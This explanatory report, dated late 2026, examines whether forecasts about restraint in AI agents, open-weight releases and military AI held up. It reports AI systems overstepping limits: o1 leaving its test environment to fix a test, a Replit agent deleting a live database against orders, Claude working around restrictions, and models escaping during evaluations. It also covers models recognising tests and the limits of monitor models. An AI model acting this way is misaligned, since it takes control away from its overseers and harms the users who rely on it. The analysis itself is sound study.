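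In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. The company called it error-prone and argued that it was better to introduce the ability while models were fairly weak, so that safety problems would come up before the stakes were high. This fits Pinker's picture of engineers who develop a technology step by step, but not the conventional wisdom Karnofsky described in 2012, under which Anthropic would have waited until it was very sure of Claude.

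Agents became ordinary commercial products in 2025. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before placing an order and handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent, asked permission by default before changing files. Users could turn these requests off with a setting whose name included the word "dangerously". In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes.

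By late 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they were less dependable at other work. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, describes a real café and a shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own, and reports that models still struggle with complicated tasks of this kind.

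In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give a commercial explanation for the rise of agents, much as they do for web access. They add that developers could not reliably build docile tools even if they wanted to, since training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If they are right, choosing not to sell agents would not have been enough to keep AI a tool, because some of the agency comes from training.

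### What would prove Pinker and LeCun wrong

A 2012 prediction that nobody would release an AI agent would have been wrong by 2023, but Pinker and LeCun predicted something much narrower.

| Forecast, stated or implied | What would cross it | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody would give an all-powerful AI control without testing it (2018) | A developer hands such an AI sweeping control, untested | Untested, because no AI is all-powerful |
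| Nobody would ever implement a machine with the single goal of making paperclips (2019) | Someone builds a powerful machine that pursues one such goal and ignores everything else | Untested, because nobody is known to have tried with a system able to do great harm |
| Nobody would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards (2019) | A developer does so | Untested, or kept if today's best models count as superintelligent |

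These outcomes are weak evidence for the forecasts, because nobody is likely to hand over "control of the universe" in a single decision. A company could give an AI control of its code, then its accounts, then its security, with some testing each time, and never do anything that Pinker ruled out. Smaller cases are more informative because they show whether people behave as he and LeCun assumed.

In April 2023 an anonymous user started Auto-GPT in continuous mode and gave it a list of goals that began with destroying humanity. The agent, which its owner called ChaosGPT, looked up nuclear weapons and posted about them on Twitter. This was a stunt, and the user was running a model rather than building one, so it doesn't disprove either forecast. Still, someone was willing to try it, and no harm followed because the model was weak. That makes Bengio's worry about the individual who doesn't care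 hard to dismiss.

Professionals also leave out obvious precautions. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by the company Replit had deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing. Replit then began separating customers' test databases from their live ones, which is standard practice in software. LeCun had said that only stupid people would leave out the brakes, but Replit's engineers were presumably not stupid. They were giving an agent that could type commands very quickly access to a system designed for people. LeCun could still fairly say that the company noticed the problem and fixed it.

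Some developers remove safeguards for a good reason. They test versions of a model that have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, to find out how much the model could help a criminal. A careful company may therefore have a very capable model without some of its usual safeguards, and depend on the test environment to contain it. LeCun's forecast would probably be wrong if such a model were superintelligent and its testers gave it an open-ended task.

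The incidents of 2026 are the strongest evidence against Pinker's reasoning, though not against his literal words. He treated testing as something that happens before a system can do damage. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July did so during a test, and some of Claude's unintended actions on real websites took place during evaluations. Nobody had given these models control of anything important. At least one route to serious harm therefore does not require people to skip the tests, the premise Pinker found absurd.

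Test results may also be misleading. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use than Pinker assumed.

His other premise, that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant, has held up better, since models mostly do. A participant in the 2023 discussion considered an old example in which a magic broom, told to fill a cauldron, floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. Almost any current model would interpret the request sensibly and stop when asked. In Anthropic's cases, though, Claude usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and it probably hadn't misread its instructions every time. Russell's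 coffee robot is a closer match, because it interprets the request correctly but gets past whatever stands between it and the coffee.

The safeguards differ from those LeCun pictured, in which a machine had an explicit objective and engineers could add a term to it and inspect the result. People usually give today's agents a goal as an instruction in ordinary language, and the agents' restraint comes from earlier training in which developers rewarded good conduct. This training resembles another of LeCun's proposals in the debate, an objective with a part that people could train. But it produces a tendency to behave well that is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers to check that a particular rule is there.

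Developers have also adopted something like his second machine, using separate models to monitor an agent and block suspicious steps. These models catch many problems, but nobody has shown that they catch all of them. Bengio gave a reason for doubt in 2019, when he said that AI systems that learn to judge other systems tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work well. Even a specialised monitor fails if it misses one harmful action.

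LeCun was right that developers would have ways to correct their systems. They have retrained models, changed standing instructions and withdrawn models from use. Bengio asked whether they could do this quickly enough. Ordinary product failures like Replit's cannot settle that question, because the damage was small enough to repair.

### Strict control of self-improving AI

The kind of autonomy that worried researchers most was an AI's ability to improve AI, which could set off an intelligence explosion. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California. The twenty-second of the 23 principles states that AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

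More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind. The California Legislature's resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), repeated the sentence word for word. The sentence uses the word "must", but it is a recommendation. It does not forbid self-improving AI or predict that developers will hold back from it, and it does not define "strict". Anthropic, whose record is now the most relevant, was not founded until 2021.

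Claude produced over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

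The principle seems to apply to Claude, although a literal reader could say it doesn't, since Anthropic designed Claude as a general assistant and people still decide what the next model will be. Anthropic builds each new Claude with increasing help from existing ones, and the principle was meant to address that process, whether or not anyone designed a single system to carry it out. Tegmark later gave the same process as the reason not to teach AI to code.

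It is harder to tell whether the control is strict. Human supervision satisfies another of the Future of Life Institute's principles, which says that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, but the supervision may not be thorough. If an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day checking the code they contributed, checking 45 times as much with the same care would take 45 hours a day. Some of the extra code may be simple or easy to test automatically, but engineers must now either read much of it less closely or leave part of the checking to AI.

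This is the pressure Gwern described, acting on a company that markets itself on safety. Principle 22 would be easier to apply if it specified how much of the work people must understand before they approve it. Because it sets no such threshold, Anthropic could go from 26% to nearly all of its research without clearly departing from the text.

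## Keeping model weights private

A developer that regrets giving its model web access can switch the access off, as Anthropic did for its internal tests in October 2026. It can also retrain an agent that behaves badly, or stop offering it. These remedies work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, and it gives up that control if it publishes the weights.

Developers made promises both to share model weights and to keep them private. OpenAI first promised to share its research and later called that a mistake. Meta at first gave its language model only to researchers, then let anyone download its models, and now keeps its strongest ones private. As of December 2026, anyone can download models that trail the best commercial ones by a few months, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all kept their strongest models closed.

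### Why publication is permanent

A model's weights are a set of files, and every copy works as well as the original. If a developer deletes the files from its website, people who have already downloaded them still have them and can pass them on. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. When OpenAI published the weights of two models in 2025, it acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that it would be unable to add safeguards afterwards or revoke anyone's access.

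Toran Bruce Richards's Auto-GPT used GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI could have cut off its access. OpenAI would not have had that control if Richards had held the weights. A developer that publishes weights must therefore judge what people will build around the model years later, with techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, a single exception is also more serious. If each of 20 developers independently has a 5% chance per year of publishing a model of a given strength, the chance that at least one has done so within three years is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. A criminal needs only one source of the weights, however many other developers refused to publish. If a developer instead offered the model through web access, it could later withdraw it, and its rivals' restraint would prevent some accidents in the meantime.

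The cost of hardware limits the damage less than one might expect. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 816 gigabytes, which two high-end Apple desktop computers can hold between them. Age is a better protection. A mistaken publication can't be reversed, but it may matter less over time. Copies of GPT-2, which OpenAI once thought too risky to publish, still circulate and worry almost nobody, because far better tools now exist for every misuse OpenAI feared.

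### What OpenAI promised to share

When OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Only the statement about patents is a firm promise, and neither mentions trained models. On an early mission page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI again described its openness in terms of conference papers and software tools.

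The founders also wanted AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. The day after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted their statement of this goal with the ending "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely", which makes it a broader commitment to openness than the one OpenAI apparently made.

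In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director and later its chief scientist, wrote in an email that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk.

The company announced this publicly in its Charter, a statement of principles. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April 2018, described the Charter as recently published. In the Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's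 official filings and found that in 2018 the company also dropped a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

In the Charter clause, OpenAI forecast its own conduct. It correctly predicted that the company would hold back more, but the clause named no specific step, so OpenAI could neither keep it nor break it. The clause's main effect was to narrow the 2015 promise, about two years and four months after OpenAI made it and ten months before the company first withheld a major model. OpenAI deserves credit for giving advance notice, but it mentioned only safety and security, and commercial competition later proved at least as important.

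### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model's weights, the training code or the dataset, because it feared that people would use the full model to generate misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a technical paper and a smaller version of the model with 124 million parameters.

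OpenAI quoted the Charter clause in support of this decision, but described the decision as an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to limit how many could do so at first, to give the field time to discuss what to publish. Withholding a trained model was unusual then. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, observed that the hard part of a new technology is generally showing that a problem can be solved. OpenAI had already done that by announcing its results.

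In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each. It published a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August, and gave selected partners the larger models early. OpenAI planned to publish the full model a few months later, unless it changed its mind because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version.

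Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model in August 2019. OpenAI released the original on 5 November 2019, after withholding the weights for almost nine months (Synced, 2019).

With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases of misuse. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown, for four ideologies, that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

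The absence of known misuse is reassuring but is little evidence about the full model. OpenAI had given it only to partners, and the replica had been public for less than three months, so most experience was with weaker versions. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to publish the full model because its text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, and a similar reason came up again in 2025. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version. The increase over the 355-million version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times as large. In a staged release, each version may seem only slightly different from the last even if the total change is large.

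Oren Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which staged the release of its own model, Grover. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but doubted that it warranted all the fanfare. Jack Clark of OpenAI answered that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. OpenAI set a modest example by delaying publication without obvious harm to research, which suggests that a developer who withholds weights unnecessarily can release them later with little harm done.

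The February statement is more fairly read as describing a decision under review than as a pledge to keep GPT-2 closed, since OpenAI had promised to discuss the subject again in six months. If it was a pledge, OpenAI withdrew it after three months, when it announced that it hoped to publish the larger versions.

### From "we were wrong" to gpt-oss

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access through an API from June 2020. It gave three reasons: the API would bring in revenue, most people would have difficulty running so large a model, and OpenAI could respond if someone misused it. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

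That week Sutskever said of the original policy, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (interview quoted in Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*). He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely potent, and he expected that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". He admitted that safety was not yet as strong a reason for secrecy as competition.

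He was more precise the following month in a talk at Stanford University, recorded as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He called open-sourcing a great thing while models are weak, because it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. He added that at some point models would become so capable that publishing them would be obviously irresponsible. He left that point open to debate, but gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including renting the space, hiring technicians and handling the paperwork.

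Sutskever's forecast is the closest to a universal one by a named person, because he predicted what "everyone" would think, but he predicted only indirectly what developers would do. His prediction about opinion has been wrong so far. Three years and nine months later, Mark Zuckerberg and many Chinese developers still favour publishing weights, and OpenAI resumed publishing them after Sutskever left in 2024.

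The Chinese company DeepSeek prompted much of that change when it published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025. That month, according to Maginative, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI later published weights of its own, though Altman first postponed the release in July for more safety tests, noting that published weights can't be pulled back.

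On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, a commercial model less than four months old, on core reasoning tests, and it ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. It had 117 billion parameters, 78 times as many as GPT-2.

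In its main safety test, OpenAI did what an attacker might do. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, using its own advanced training tools, to produce versions that were as dangerous as possible and did not refuse requests. Neither version reached the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

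This is a much stronger test than anything OpenAI did for GPT-2, because it measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's tools, but later attackers may have better ones to use on the same weights.

OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model already came close to the maliciously fine-tuned version. This comparison is sensible for a decision about one model, since withholding abilities that criminals can already download protects nobody. But if every developer relies on it, open models can become steadily more dangerous without any single release looking like a significant step. A fixed limit, such as the "High" level, guards against this as long as developers keep to it.

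### Meta's changes of position

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had fine-tuned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600.

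Meta had tried to restrict access to the weights, so the leak does not count as a crossing by Meta, just as an AI's escape from a test environment does not count as one by its developer. But Meta's method depended on every recipient keeping a file secret.

On 18 July 2023, less than five months after announcing LLaMA, Meta deliberately published the weights of Llama 2 and allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies. Three days later it signed the White House commitments, which included a promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights. Because the promise covered only unreleased weights, Meta could keep it and still publish any weights it chose.

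Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended Meta's policy of releasing open models in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends it as one of the clearest explanations of the policy. Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In an April 2024 interview, he said Meta would not open-source a model if a change in its abilities made that irresponsible. In July 2025, when he announced that Meta would pursue "superintelligence", he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

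In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

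Zuckerberg delivered the first, a small model called Muse Glimmer, on 10 August. In an accompanying essay, he warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He also wanted the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones (Reuters, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*). Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

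On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it is most likely the older Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta said the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. A few days earlier it had announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power applies at least as much to these two models as to anything Meta has published.

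The licence for Muse Spark Open sets conditions, including a separate agreement for companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst offenders. The licence gives Meta grounds to sue someone who misuses the model but no way to take the model back.

Meta has not broken any clear promise, and it published the open models that Zuckerberg said would come. Like OpenAI, it now keeps its strongest model closed and offers weaker ones for download.

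### How far open models trail the frontier

The best open model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag from the date when a closed model on public sale first matched or beat its score on a combined index of AI tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

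Other estimates vary with the method and the kind of task. Hugging Face put the gap at two to five months on a general ranking, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

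The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on new tasks. All these figures also count from the day a closed model went on sale, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

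Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese models would have beaten the best Western open model in mid-October if Meta and the American start-up Reflection had not just announced theirs. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be part of the reason these models stay close to the best closed ones. It can transfer some of a model's abilities even if the weights are secret, because it requires only the model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distillation, while Zuckerberg defended the practice in his August essay as learning from what anyone can observe.

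### Two claims, scored separately

No named person seems to have explicitly predicted that nobody would publish powerful model weights. Such a prediction would now be wrong on most interpretations, but the date it became wrong depends on the definition of "powerful", which has changed repeatedly.

| What "powerful" means | A published model that fits | Outcome for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Writes convincing text, OpenAI's worry in February 2019 | The replica of GPT-2, August 2019 | Crossed |
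| Close to the best closed models in general ability | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024, 71 days behind by Raschka's measure | Crossed |
| Can turn security fixes into working attacks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Crossed |
| Can set up a biology laboratory by itself, Sutskever's example in April 2023 | None known | Untested |

In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it could write plausible news stories. Six years later OpenAI published a model that wrote far better. By then the company's stated concerns were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had some grounds for the change, since GPT-2 had done little visible harm. But a promise not to publish "powerful" models means little if the developer can redefine "powerful" whenever it has a new model to release.

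OpenAI's "High" level is more precise, though it binds only OpenAI. Since July 2025, the company has treated several of its leading models as High in biology as a precaution. The best open models have since scored higher than the earliest of these models on general tests, so other developers have probably published weights that OpenAI would have had to keep private under its own rule.

The narrower practice of keeping the strongest models' weights private has lasted much longer. OpenAI last published the weights of a flagship language model with GPT-2, and has kept them private for the six and a half years since GPT-3. Google published T5, one of its strongest language models, in 2019, but has kept its leading models closed since LaMDA in 2021, while releasing smaller open models under the name Gemma. Anthropic has never published the weights of any Claude model. None of the three companies'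 best models is known to have leaked. As of 5 December 2026, the prediction of restraint has held for these companies' strongest models, although none of them has promised to keep withholding weights indefinitely.

This record is weaker evidence of self-restraint than its length suggests, because keeping weights private is also profitable. A company that sells access to a model would be giving its product to competitors if it published the weights. Sutskever said in April 2023 that competition was the reason for secrecy at the time and that safety would become the reason later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened, since both motives lead to the same decision. The gpt-oss release is more informative, although OpenAI's choice to hold back its best model was also profitable. OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish weights then, but it still withheld those of its strongest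 model, GPT-5, which it launched as a closed product two days later.

Keeping weights private creates a delay between when a developer first sells a new ability and when anyone can use it unsupervised. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, and it produced working one-click attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch estimated that closed models had been about as good at this work six to seven months earlier. During those months, the closed models' developers could watch for this kind of use and block the accounts responsible, which nobody can do when someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own hardware.

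## Keeping AI out of weapons and war

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose its customers, and the military has been the most disputed customer. Explicit promises from developers about internet access or autonomy are hard to find, but Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, six robot makers and thousands of individual researchers all put limits on military use in writing, so we can compare their exact words with what they did later.

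AI developers have dropped their broadest limits on military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons, and OpenAI's rules in 2023 banned all military use of its models, but in 2026 both agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Narrower promises, mostly about weapons that choose their own targets, have lasted longer.

### Four kinds of military use

Armed forces use AI in roughly four ways. They use it for drafting, searching and planning in offices, much as any large organisation does. They also use it to analyse intelligence, for example by sorting intercepted messages or picking out vehicles in drone footage. In targeting support, software proposes what to strike and a person decides. An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving that attack.

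One general-purpose model can contribute to all four. A model that summarises emails can also summarise intercepted messages, then rank the people mentioned in them as possible targets. A promise not to build weapons therefore does little to restrain a company that sells a general model and lets customers decide how to use it.

American policy does not forbid the fourth kind, autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testing, senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. So when the Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses" of a model, those uses can include autonomous weapons.

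### DeepMind's condition and Google's list

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later told interviewers that the terms of the sale barred the use of DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. That wording would rule out even an army's use of it for office work, which makes this the broadest military pledge any leading developer has described. Neither company published the terms, so outsiders cannot check who had the power to change them.

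Google's pledge followed a staff protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition in 2018 against Google's involvement, and the company let the contract expire, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The defence software company Palantir took over the work.

On 7 June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a list of applications the company would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

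The list clearly ruled out autonomous weapons and probably ruled out software designed for targeting, but it allowed office use and much intelligence analysis. It may even have allowed Maven, because software that labels vehicles in a video does not itself injure anyone, although an analyst may use the labels to choose a target.

For a while, Google did less military work than the list permitted. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But by December 2022 it had won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion. Selling general computing services to the military did not break the 2018 promise.

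### How Google came back

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, who by then ran the company's combined AI laboratory, explained the change in a post he wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and said it would proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the foreseeable risks.

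In an interview later that year, Hassabis denied that he had compromised on the 2014 condition. He said Google had updated its position because the world had become more dangerous, but that its principles had not changed and had always required the benefits to outweigh the harm by a wide margin. The 2018 text did contain such a test, but it also contained the list, which was the only part that specified things Google would refuse to do whatever the benefits.

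Five months after the change, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to warfighting.

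In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform running on Gemini, Google's main model. By March 2026 Google was offering Gemini agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified work. Most of this appears to be office use, which the 2014 condition would have ruled out, although the 2018 list would have allowed it.

Google did withdraw from one weapons project, a year after deleting its promise not to build weapons. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that a commander could direct by voice, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was pulling out. Its official reason was a lack of resources. According to records that Bloomberg reviewed, the decision followed an internal ethics review, so somebody at the company was apparently still applying something like the old promise.

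On 28 April Google confirmed that it had agreed to supply Gemini for classified work and "any lawful government purpose". The day before, more than 580 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. Google and the government agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Next Web reads this wording as advice rather than a prohibition, and notes that nobody defined "appropriate". The government can also ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings, and Google cannot see what people do with Gemini on networks cut off from the internet.

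The Next Web describes Google as distinguishing between selling general access to its models and building particular weapons. Google drew a similar distinction in 2018, when it ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. A general model doesn't have that purpose, so Google could perhaps have signed the April agreement without deleting the list. The word "implementation" in the list would have been a bigger problem, because a Pentagon team could implement Gemini as part of a targeting system.

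### The researchers who signed in 2018

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. More than 5,000 people have signed, including Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg, Elon Musk and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

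Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind over the classified agreement, argues that several of these people have broken their word. This is one participant's account, and he was campaigning against the deal. He describes private conversations only in outline, so readers cannot check much of what he says.

Turner says that in February 2026 he organised a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that about 250 colleagues signed it. He then wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. By his account, he gave Hassabis the proposal on 1 April and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they had not done so when Google signed a deal. He also recalls senior managers assuring him that Google's leaders would never accept an "all lawful use" deal.

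Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon by signing a legal brief. Turner believes Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave, and infers from the deal's weak terms that Dean made no such threat. Turner is guessing about both Dean's influence and his private conduct.

The dispute over the pledge itself is about what counts as "support". Turner argues that Google builds some of the best AI in the world, supplies it to a military that wants autonomous weapons, and has given up any right to restrict lawful uses. He thinks staying at Google to improve that AI amounts to supporting the weapons. The obvious defence is that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon has put Gemini in an autonomous weapon.

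On the available evidence, the defence holds for "participate" but is weaker for "support". A pledge counts as broken only if there is a known act that breaks it, so these signatories' pledges count as kept for now. But the agreement makes it very hard for anyone at Google to discover such an act. Turner asks signatories in this position to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or resign. The first two would require relatively little sacrifice.

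### Wider permission from OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta wrote their limits into rules for customers. Such rules are a kind of pledge, since a developer that bans a use implies that it won't sell its product for that use.

By March 2023, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" activities because of their high risk of physical harm. OpenAI deleted the phrase on 10 January 2024, as The Intercept reported two days later, but kept a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons". The company said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency.

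That December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve systems that defend against drones. On a literal reading, a system that shoots down drones could count as a weapon, although OpenAI stressed that the work was defensive. In a year, OpenAI had gone from ruling out military customers to a joint project with an arms company.

In July 2023, Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 2 similarly forbade "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than those of China and other rivals.

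A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes linked to the army, had built a military chatbot from an older Llama model. Meta said they had no permission to use it. The ban had therefore restrained American contractors, which obey licences, more than it restrained the Chinese military, and the exception removed that disadvantage.

### The robot makers

On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) published an open letter. They promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review, where possible, how customers intended to use the robots. They worried that armed robots would damage public trust in the whole industry.

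The pledge covers even a gun that a person aims and fires by remote control, which none of the promises about autonomous weapons would rule out. But it allows an unarmed robot to scout for an army, and the signatories wrote that they did not object to technologies governments already used for defence.

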